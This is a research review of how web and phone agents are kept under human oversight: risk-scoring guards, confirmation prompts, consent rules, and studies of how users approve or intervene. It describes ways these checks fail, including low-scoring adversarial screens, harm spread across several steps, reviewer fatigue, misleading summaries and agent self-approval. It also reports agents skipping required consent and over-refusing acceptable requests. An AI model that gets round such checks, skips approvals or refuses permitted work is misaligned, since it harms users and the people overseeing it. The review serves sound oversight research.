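*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets users of agents that operate phone apps choose how much risk to accept, which a yes-or-no judge does not allow. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, determines whether the agent should abort, reconsider, or ask the user to confirm.

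The difficulty is where to put the threshold, because a score of 0.6 needn't mean a 60% chance of harm. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples, whether or not the scores are accurate as probabilities:

1. Collect n past steps that played no part in training the Guardian. Label each one harmful or harmless, and record its score.
2. Choose a budget α, which is the largest acceptable share of steps that are harmful and that the agent carries out anyway.
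3. For each possible threshold τ, count the harmful steps that scored τ or less. Call this number H(τ).
4. Use the highest threshold for which (H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose there are 99 past steps and the budget is 5%. Eight of the steps are harmful, with scores of 0.12, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62, 0.78, 0.90 and 0.97. One of the harmless steps scored 0.61, and no other score lies between 0.61 and 0.62.

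| Threshold | Harmful steps let through | (H + 1) / 100 | Within the 5% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 | 3% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 4 | 5% | Yes |
| 0.62 | 5 | 6% | No |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7% | No |

The agent therefore acts on its own when the score is 0.61 or lower.

The added 1 stands for the next step, whose label is not yet known. The method assumes the worst case, in which that step is harmful and gets through. Suppose the label were known and the threshold were set using all 100 steps, letting through at most five harmful ones. If the new step is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is one of those five is at most 5%. Because the real threshold is based on the worst case, it is never higher than this one and lets through no more harm.

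The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new steps would not change their joint probabilities. This is roughly true if all the steps come from the same mix of users, apps and tasks. It fails if an app changes its layout, or if an attacker designs a screen to get a low score. Steps within one task also depend on each other, so Feng and colleagues keep whole stretches of a task together when they divide their data. They also describe a version that gives more weight to examples from the apps the agent now uses most, but don't claim it restores the full guarantee.

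Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weaker than Feng and colleagues claim. They write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of what the agent does autonomously, but their formula limits them to 1% of all the steps it *proposes*. If the agent proposes 100 steps and carries out 50, a 5% budget allows five harmful ones, or 10% of what it did. The formula also counts every harmful step equally, whether it reveals a postcode or empties a bank account. If harmful proposals are rare enough, the budget permits all of them. The rule would have let every harmful step through if the example had contained four instead of eight.

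### What CORA achieved

On 1,075 held-out steps with a harm budget of 5%, the method chose a threshold of 0.952. The agent carried out 90.0% of the steps, and 2.4% of all steps were harmful ones that got through. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, these figures were 89.0% and 1.9%, so the method's practical benefit was removing the need to guess the threshold. In another test, which compared the Diagnostician with a simple set of rules, harm reached 5.67% at the same threshold, exceeding the budget. The agent also carried out more steps in that test (93.3%), which suggests that the Diagnostician released some actions the Guardian had held back, and the guarantee doesn't cover those releases.

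The researchers also wrote 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 harmless ones. In the harmful tasks, 4.37% of steps with CORA were harmful and went ahead, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent, without any guard. CORA's advantage was in "Goal Achievement Rate", at 79.8% against 44.4%, but by the paper's formula this is the share of steps carried out, whether or not the agent achieved the goal. Some of the published figures also can't be right as defined. For GPT-5 mini, harmful steps that went ahead make up 0.40% of all steps but only 0.34% of the steps carried out, and the second share can't be smaller than the first. Comparisons on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence.

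Actual task success was measured on 20 harmless tasks in AndroidWorld, another phone benchmark. AutoGLM completed six of them alone and eight with CORA. This suggests that the guard doesn't interfere with harmless tasks, but the difference is too small to show an improvement.

It is unclear how often CORA would interrupt a user. It called the Diagnostician at 19.2% of steps in the harmful tasks and 0.4% in the harmless ones, but a call may end with the agent reconsidering without asking the user. The scoring scheme counts reconsidering as the right response to an agent's own mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient, and asking the user as the right response to malicious text on the screen. On MobileRisk, a benchmark by other researchers, CORA flagged 76.5% of the risky cases but also 53.9% of the safe ones. Since the false-alarm rate varies this much between tests, a calibrated threshold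 may not work as well on new apps, and websites are a bigger change still.

### Recognising situations that call for a question

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, train the agent itself to decide when to ask. It works from screenshots of phones, tablets, desktop computers and websites, and classifies each one as normal or as one of four "untrustworthy" types:

- something has gone wrong, such as a lost connection or an unexpected pop-up;
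- the next action is sensitive, such as granting access to the user's location;
- the instruction lacks a necessary detail;
- several options would satisfy the instruction.

The agent must act on a normal screen and ask the user on any other. Once the user answers, the agent chooses again, but this time it can't ask. For example, if a pop-up covers the page and the user says to click "Close", the agent clicks it.

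The ban on a second question keeps the agent from pestering the user, but one reply may not be enough. A traveller asked to choose between two flights might answer, "Which one has more legroom?" The agent would then have to act on the page before the traveller has chosen a flight. It could ask again at the next step, which is safe if it has only opened a page of seat details, but by then it may have clicked "Book". For approval requests, a better rule would be to treat any unclear reply as a no.

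Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots, about 60% of them untrustworthy, and had annotators write the questions and answers in advance. They tested whether the agent's action matched the correct one. These are the results for their largest trained model and the best of 13 existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

| Type of screen | Best existing model overall | VeriOS |
|---|---|---|
| Several options | 16.7% | 47.6% |
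| Missing detail | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Something has gone wrong | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 70.1% |

The paper gives overall scores of 73.8% for VeriOS and 54.0% for the existing models, but it weights the five types equally for VeriOS and by number of screens for the existing models. Weighted by screens, VeriOS scores about 70.4%, still a large improvement. Part of that improvement probably comes from having the user's answers. The existing models may not have received any, since their scores on normal screens match an earlier test in which they got none, and a model without the user's answer can only guess which option she prefers.

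There is little evidence on risky actions in particular. The percentages imply a test set of 187 screens, of which 27 showed a sensitive action. GPT-4o handled 81.5% of those correctly without special training, and VeriOS handled only about three more. Neither the success rates nor the classification accuracy shows how often the agent asked a needless question on a normal screen. That number would matter a great deal in real use, because normal screens are likely to make up far more than 40% of the total.

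### Scoring agents on the rules they were given

A guard can also fail because the agent ignores a rule it was told to follow. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 375 web tasks in three business applications: GitLab for software projects, a shop's administration pages and SuiteCRM for customer records. Each task comes with rules, called policies, for a total of 3,057. Some limit which pages the agent may open or forbid it to invent data. Of these policies, 322 require the agent to get the user's consent before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer's record.

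The main score, *Completion under Policy*, counts a task only if the agent finishes it and breaks none of its rules. An agent that deletes the right record without the required approval scores zero, even though it completed the task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed within policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

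On average, the agents broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed, even though every observation they received included the rules. The most capable agent, Agent Workflow Memory, committed 37 consent breaches, compared with four for WorkArena-Legacy. An agent can therefore achieve a high completion rate partly by skipping approvals. WebVoyager had the smallest drop between the two columns, but Levy and colleagues think this is because it rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. The gap between the columns is more useful than the rates themselves, which are weak evidence about current agents because all three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

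The benchmark tests consent with a program that compares the agent's message with a required text and then always approves the request. It therefore never tests whether the agent stops when the user says no. The score also doesn't penalize needless requests, so an agent could ask before every click and lose no points unless the extra messages kept it from finishing.

The benchmark also ranks an organisation's rules above the user's preferences, and the user's preferences above the task. If a company requires private code repositories, the agent must refuse to make one public even when the user asks. A guard with only "approve" and "reject" buttons doesn't cover this case, because the user's approval isn't enough.

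### Can one action reveal the risk?

Magentic-UI, CORA and VeriOS all make their decision just before a single action, which assumes that the risk is visible at that point. But a button labelled "Continue" opens a page for choosing seats on one airline's site and charges a saved card on another. The site's code determines which happens, and the page may mention it only in small print. Even an action that seems passive can have an effect, as when opening a message sends the other person a read receipt.

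Feng and colleagues tested how much the action itself contributes by removing it from the Guardian's input, leaving only the goal, the screen and the history. They expected clearly worse results, because the same screen can contain both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". At the calibrated thresholds, harm rose only from 2.42% to 2.70%, and the agent carried out about 90% of steps either way. Most of the useful information apparently came from the action's context. This suggests that a web agent should be cautious about every ambiguous click on a checkout page, whatever the button's label.

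The risky action may also come long after the mistake. If the agent chose Newark ten steps ago, the request to approve a $480 payment comes when the traveller is focused on the price. Magentic-UI partly addresses this by having users approve a plan before work begins, and several participants used the chance to add their own preferences. But Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more within a step than its description said, so approving the plan didn't cover everything the agent went on to do.

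Harm can also build up over several actions. Suppose the agent requests travel insurance quotes from eight companies and gives each one the traveller's date of birth, address and medical conditions, which every form requires. She might have approved any single request but refused to share her medical history with all eight companies if asked about them together.

CORA's tests are designed to exclude harm that builds up over several steps. The researchers wrote tasks in which one identifiable step caused the harm, and annotators labelled each step without seeing what came next. This makes the labels more consistent, but if no single step counts as harmful, the measured harm is zero and the statistical guarantee holds however much the traveller has disclosed.

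Small risks add up over a long task even when the labels are right. If each step is allowed a 1% risk of harm, a 30-step task could contain 0.3 harmful actions on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 26%. A user who hears "1%" may well think it applies to the whole task.

A guard needs a record of the first seven insurance companies to detect that the agent is contacting an eighth. The Guardian and Magentic-UI's judge both receive some history, so they could in principle detect the pattern, although the judge is prompted to assess only the proposed action. VeriOS decides from the instruction and the current screenshot, so it would have no record of the earlier forms. Some checks in ST-WebAgentBench cover a whole task by counting actions, looking for a particular sequence or comparing everything the agent typed with the correct data.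 A guard could apply similar checks while the agent works, for example by asking the traveller before the agent sends her medical details to a third company.

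## Confirmation prompts in commercial products and how well people use them

Most companies that sell web agents have them ask the user for approval just before a purchase, a message or another step with consequences. This request, often called a confirmation prompt, protects the user only if the agent asks at the right steps and the user notices when something is wrong. OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask. There is less evidence on how well people review what they approve, and most of it suggests they do it poorly.

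### What the products stop for

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company decided when Operator, its first browsing agent, should stop. Staff sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily that harm could be reversed. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, including stock trades and banking transactions. On email services and similar sites, it used a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent that followed in July kept the confirmations and watch mode, and still refused tasks such as transfers between financial accounts.

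Auto Browse, Google's agent for the Chrome browser, pauses before it completes a purchase or posts on social media, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. With access to Google's password manager, it can also work on sites that require a login. Users can give it a budget.

On 28 September 2026, Shopify released tools that let a browser agent fill in and submit the checkout page open in a shopper's tab. Its documentation tells agents to show the buyer the order and the total, and to get permission before placing the order. According to Search Engine Journal, Shopify does not accept as permission a signature identifying the agent, an existing approval to pay through Shop Pay, or a checkout page that is ready to submit. If the payment needs an extra security check, control returns to the buyer. Otherwise the shop seems to depend on the agent's developer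 to follow the instructions, since it can't easily tell whether the agent asked the buyer.

ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for its personal agents, lets the user review the items and total cost, then approve the purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Financial Express. The biometric check doesn't prove that the user read the order, but it should stop an agent from approving its own purchases. Self-approval was possible in Magentic-UI, whose agent could approve its own actions once researchers had disabled its protections.

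Anthropic is moving away from confirmation prompts. It announced in an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions in most of its Claude apps would soon start in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked. Anthropic didn't say in the update whether this includes Claude for Chrome, its browser extension.

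### Consent for an action, a site or a budget

With the prompts above, users approve one action at a time. A product could instead let them approve a whole site, or set limits in advance and let the agent act freely within them. For example, OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT Wallet users set spending limits or conditions for particular products and leave the purchase to the agent.

Users can easily understand permission granted per site, but a single airline site includes both a harmless list of fares and a "Pay now" button. Coding agents already have this problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

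Spending limits have a different weakness. Suppose our traveller authorises an agent to spend up to $3,000 on a week's holiday. The agent finds nonstop flights for $1,700 and a plain hotel for $1,200, or flights with a stop for $900 and a better hotel for $1,900. The totals are $2,900 and $2,800, so the limit permits both and gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. The agent also can't tell from the limit whether she would be happier with a $2,000 holiday and $1,000 left over.

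The order of purchases matters too. If the agent buys the $1,700 flights first and the plain hotel then sells out, the cheapest remaining room may cost $1,400. The agent would then have to ask her for another $100, and if the flights are non-refundable, she could no longer choose the cheaper ones. She also hasn't said whether the $3,000 includes meals, baggage fees and charges paid at the hotel desk.

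| Form of consent | What the traveller agrees to | What she leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | These flights at $1,700 | Whether the rest of the trip will still fit the budget |
| Per site | Anything the agent does on the airline's site | Price, fare conditions and extras |
| In advance, within limits | Any holiday spending up to $3,000 | How to divide the money, and which risks to accept |

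The traveller can close some of these gaps by adding rules such as "refundable fares only" or "no more than $1,500 on flights", but she has to think of each one before she sees what is on offer.

People may not want to commit themselves that far ahead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or denied each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

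The participants who wrote rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case. Badly chosen rules explain little of this, because participants were prompted about 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead and approved them. Perhaps they assumed that any action they were asked about was probably fine, but the study can't confirm that.

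Some approvals in this study may have been reasonable. In the case-by-case group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The "ask" choices are more convincing because they show directly how reluctant people were to decide on a whole category in advance.

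### How often the agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May for a version of Operator built on its o3 model and reported 94%. The July system card for ChatGPT agent gave lower figures for both versions of Operator.

| Agent | Recall when first reported | Recall in the July 2025 card |
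|---|---|---|
| Operator, original version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI doesn't explain the change, though a revised test would account for it. The differences between the agents are about as small as the differences between the cards, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the agents. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate, because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

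ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Its missed deferrals must therefore have been mostly in less critical categories, where they matter less, though a user might still be annoyed if the agent changed her seat on a flight without asking.

None of the three cards reports how often the agents asked needlessly, so the high recall may partly come from asking too often. OpenAI could have measured needless prompts, since the Operator card reports the equivalent figure for refusals. Operator complied with only 55% of the acceptable requests in a standard test set, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Independent evidence on needless questions is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder cites a December 2025 test of several AI browsers by The Verge, in which the assistants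 kept asking questions or making mistakes even when ordering shoes.

The Operator card also claims that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI had run the model on 100 typical prompts and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

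The card doesn't show how OpenAI arrived at the 90% reduction, but it seems to depend on users catching nearly every mistake they are asked to approve. If Operator asks before 92% of harmful mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of those for a 90% reduction. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%.

### What users do with the prompts

The most detailed data on real users comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching for trouble.

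That may be right, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for approval in 11%. Anthropic used Claude itself to sort the stops by reason, and cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

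By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic believes many users were clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, since 97% would also be the right rate if 97% of the actions were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* lists habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving as possible reasons for repeated approval. An agent that learns from past approvals could mistake any of these for trust and ask less often.

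To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking a person to review everything as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

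These results probably exaggerate how careless people are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirmation prompts but asks for more independent verification of the company's security claims.

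The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose prompts ask only whether to allow an action, without giving any context. A web agent's request to click "Continue" would be similarly uninformative.

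Users do reject proposals when they have something meaningful to judge. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Comparing this with the 3% rejection rate for single actions isn't entirely fair, because people reject plans over taste as well as safety. But the difference suggests that the same users who routinely approve commands are willing to say no.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

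Company logs record what large numbers of people did when their own work was at stake, but outsiders can't check the logs, which rarely show whether an approval was right. In laboratory experiments, researchers can judge whether an approval was right because they know in advance which pages contain a trap, but the participants are few and have little to lose.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on the web in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. *Dark patterns* are page designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The researchers built 16 websites in the style of well-known shopping, video and social media sites, each containing a different dark pattern.

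They began by testing six agents without human supervision. Operator did best, avoiding the trap on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five. The four agents built from general-purpose language models had no such safeguard, and they didn't always act on problems they detected. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected a duplicate item in its cart but checked out anyway.

Next, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions, and didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. To supervise, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and the browser in another. They could pause the video. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection. A questionnaire and an interview followed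 each task.

These are the shares of participants who avoided the trap. The first five rows are the sites where Operator had stopped to ask when it ran alone:

| Trap | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
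| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the other 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Across all 16 sites, the average share of people who avoided the trap rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trap in 14 of 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone avoided the trap either way, and a decline in two. The percentage for each site comes from only about 11 people. One of the declines, on a site that gave a misleading impression of what other people had done, is a difference of one person.

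Operator itself may account for much of the improvement. On 11 sites it had already avoided the trap, so a supervisor only had to let the video run. The other five sites are a better test of human review because Operator left the decision to the user. Participants avoided those traps only 54% of the time, though that was up from 33% when working alone.

Even 54% may overstate how often participants noticed the trap. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and ending it counted as avoiding the trap even if they hadn't noticed the trap. The score has no penalty for leaving a task unfinished, so a supervisor who skipped every task would have scored 100%.

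The researchers also concluded that supervision narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing, an effect they call *attentional tunnelling*. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the site and realised they might be too small. Another never saw the alternatives because the agent had already clicked on one product. Eight people described switching back and forth between the two panels, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

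The questionnaire results are weaker evidence of this. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 answers in each condition, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. Participants also had less to notice when Operator had avoided the manipulation.

Participants also felt a loss of control. They were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves. They were frustrated when it chose between several reasonable products without consulting them, and one suggested that it present its top three choices. This problem was probably smaller for Operator's real users, who could take over the browser, than for participants, who were watching a recording and couldn't redirect the agent. But taking over wouldn't have helped users who hadn't noticed that there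 was a choice to make.

### Would fewer prompts restore attention?

One response to habitual approval is to ask less often and choose the moments better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more can make coding agents less safe, because each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention. For example, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. If a guard sends them all to the user, she is soon so tired that she catches only 20% of the harmful ones, or two. If it sends her only 40 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and she catches 70% of those, she stops five or six.

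There seems to be room for fewer prompts. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. Almost half of the actions came from software work, so the share could be quite different for shopping or travel.

The argument depends on people becoming more attentive when prompts are rarer, and the evidence for that is weak. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and 5% later on. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not the low initial rate.

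In a third group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Most of the prompts these participants saw therefore concerned an action they might want to refuse. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 60% in the group that reviewed everything. But the study took only about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

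*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on timing. Its method estimates the chance that each step goes wrong and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the work from that point. It then works backwards from the end of the task to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task, and each step takes 20 seconds to redo. The agent has to repeat seven steps (140 seconds) if the user checks only at the end, but three (60 seconds) if she checks after step 4.

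In one study, 48 people monitored a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when people checked the agent's work at chosen points during the task, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. These checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints.

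This is evidence for timing prompts better, but not for using fewer of them, because the comparison group had only one check per task. The errors were ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and the method assumes that a user who checks will recognise them. The study measured how quickly people finished, so it doesn't show whether better-timed prompts would make them more likely to notice a hidden charge.

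Better information in a prompt might help more than better timing. Tang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a confirmation that shows which parts of the page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. A prompt that listed three flights with their fare conditions would at least give the traveller something to compare, though a manipulated agent could pass on a manipulated summary. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers out with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries.

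Companies could find out what works by planting errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. A travel product might occasionally ask the user to approve a booking to the wrong city, without placing it, and record whether she objects. To test whether fewer prompts work better, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see many or few prompts, over sessions long enough to be tiring, and plant the same bad purchases in both groups. Neither Yan's short session nor Anthropic's experiment, which had no group with fewer prompts, provides that comparison.

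## When and why people step in while an agent works

Researchers can plant errors to test whether people catch a bad action, but to find out when people step in during ordinary use, they have to record sessions and look at what users did. Two groups have done this with web agents. Guo and colleagues collected 400 sessions from 20 people in a dataset called CowCorpus. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *‘Here, Let Me Help’*, observed 30 people in a laboratory.

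### How CowCorpus was made

Twenty participants installed CowPilot, a Chrome extension whose agent highlights each action it proposes before carrying it out. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Participants could let it continue, pause it or take over as often as they liked. Each participant did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. Together, the participants and the agent performed over 4,200 actions, an average of ten to eleven per session.

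This design gives people a fair chance to step in, but they have to keep watching the agent. On assigned tasks, the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9. On tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. Participants gave an average answer of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, which is neutral, when asked whether the agent had made the work faster.

The way the data was collected probably affected how often people intervened. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may leave out some messy sessions. They also earned a fixed $0.50 per task, which rewarded finishing quickly more than correcting small details.

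The mix of tasks also makes CowCorpus better evidence about everyday browsing than about what people do when the agent is about to spend their money. Looking up information was a common choice for nearly everyone, but shopping or booking was common for only five of the 20 participants. Two participants also used some of their own tasks to test the agent's security, for example with hidden instructions or inappropriate requests, so they had a reason not to stop it when it misbehaved.

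### Measuring an intervention

Guo and colleagues use four measures to describe how people intervene: frequency, intensity, position in the task and handback rate. An invented session with our traveller illustrates these measures.

| Action | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agent | Opens the airline's site, types "New York", selects Newark |
| 4 | Traveller | Changes Newark to JFK |
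| 5–7 | Agent | Enters the dates, searches, opens the cheapest fare |
| 8–9 | Traveller | Goes back and selects "nonstop only" |
| 10 | Agent | Opens the cheapest nonstop flight |
| 11–12 | Traveller | Enters her passport details and pays |

Here is a simple way to calculate the measures for this session:

- **Frequency** is how often she steps in, which is three times.
- **Intensity** is how much she does each time. She performs five actions in three interventions, an average of 1.7.
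- **Position** is how far into the task she steps in. Her interventions begin at actions 4, 8 and 11 of 12, or 0.33, 0.67 and 0.92 of the way through, for an average of 0.64.
- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which she returns control to the agent. She does this after two of the three, so the rate is 67%.

Now suppose another traveller lets the agent perform the first seven actions and does the last five himself. Both travellers performed 42% of the actions, and the average position is nearly the same (0.64 and 0.67). But he stepped in only once and never handed control back. The first traveller might welcome a short question about the airport and another about stops, while he might prefer that the agent prepare the search and leave the rest to him. The share of work done by the human is the easiest figure to report, but it would not show this difference.

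The unit of counting matters for the same reason. The first session has three interventions but five human actions, so "she intervened in 25% of steps" and "she performed 42% of steps" are both correct. Readers comparing intervention rates across studies need to know whether the researchers counted interventions or human actions.

### Why people stepped in

Guo and colleagues group the motives into three kinds: people corrected the agent's errors, enforced preferences that the agent hadn't met or they hadn't stated, and helped with pages that were difficult for the agent. The traveller might step in because the agent entered the wrong month, chose a flight with a stop, or couldn't operate the calendar on the airline's site.

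A question from the agent would help with some of these more than others. If the traveller never said she wanted a nonstop flight, the agent could have asked. If she did say so and the agent didn't follow it, asking again would only annoy her, and the agent should instead check the proposed flight against her instruction. With a difficult calendar, the agent may detect that it is stuck after a few failed clicks and could hand her the browser.

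Errors are harder to handle by asking, because an agent that enters the wrong month usually has no sign that anything is wrong. It would need to check its own work before it had any reason to ask.

Researchers often can't tell these motives apart from a log of clicks alone. When the traveller changes Newark to JFK, she may be correcting an error, if her instruction said JFK, or adding a preference she hadn't mentioned. Or she may have said "any airport" and changed her mind when she saw the map. The click is the same in all three cases, so researchers also have to read the instruction, and in the last case they would have to ask her.

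The mix of reasons for stepping in should also change as models improve. GPT-4o was already an old model when Guo and colleagues published their results, and a stronger one would probably make fewer wrong clicks and handle more calendars. It would still have no way to determine which airport the traveller preferred unless she had told it or it had a record of her earlier choices. Unstated preferences may therefore account for a larger share of interventions with newer agents, even if people step in less often overall.

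The list of motives does not include giving permission. An agent may need to stop because it lacks the authority to act, but a user who is content with a proposed payment has no reason to take over the browser. Recordings of interventions are therefore a poor guide to where an agent should request approval.

### Four styles of working with an agent

Guo and colleagues also sorted users into four groups according to how they intervened:

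- *Hands-off* users watched and never intervened.
- *Hands-on* users supervised the agent closely and stepped in to direct it.
- *Collaborative* users shared the task with the agent, each doing some of the work.
- *Takeover* users took control of the task from the agent.

In the data prepared for training models to predict interventions, the takeover group stepped in less often than the hands-on group, at 11 of 131 steps (8.4%) compared with 37 of 296 (12.5%). The name "takeover" makes sense if it refers to what people did once they had control. The second traveller above, for example, intervened only once, but the agent did nothing after that.

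If these styles are stable, they can help an agent decide when to ask. A collaborative user might welcome a question about seats that would annoy a hands-off one. But the evidence for stability is weak. The study split twenty people into four groups, an average of five each, and the takeover group had only 11 intervention steps, so one person's unusual behavior could change the result.

A clustering method will divide people into groups even when their behaviour varies along a continuous scale. For example, it could sort 20 people into four height groups that describe those 20 people correctly, but the boundaries would fall in different places in a new sample.

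The groups may also partly reflect differences in the tasks. Someone who mostly asks the agent to look up facts has little reason to intervene and may seem hands-off, but the same person might intervene often when booking a family holiday. The researchers set half the tasks in CowCorpus, so comparing people on those tasks alone would remove much of this difference. Researchers could also sort people using half of their sessions and check whether the other half puts them in the same groups. If many people changed groups, an agent would do better to judge each situation than to assign its user a type.

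### Helping without stopping the agent

Kim and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour in the laboratory. They gave participants 12 structured tasks in shopping, travel and information-seeking on live websites, then analysed the interaction logs, what users typed and screen recordings. Their taxonomy classifies each intervention by the reason for it and the form it took.

The main distinction in form is between *explicit* and *implicit* interventions. In an explicit intervention, the user halts the agent or overrides what it is doing. In an implicit one, the user guides the agent or prepares the page while it continues to work. For example, a traveller intervenes explicitly if she stops the agent and selects JFK, and implicitly if she closes a pop-up so that the agent can read the list of fares behind it.

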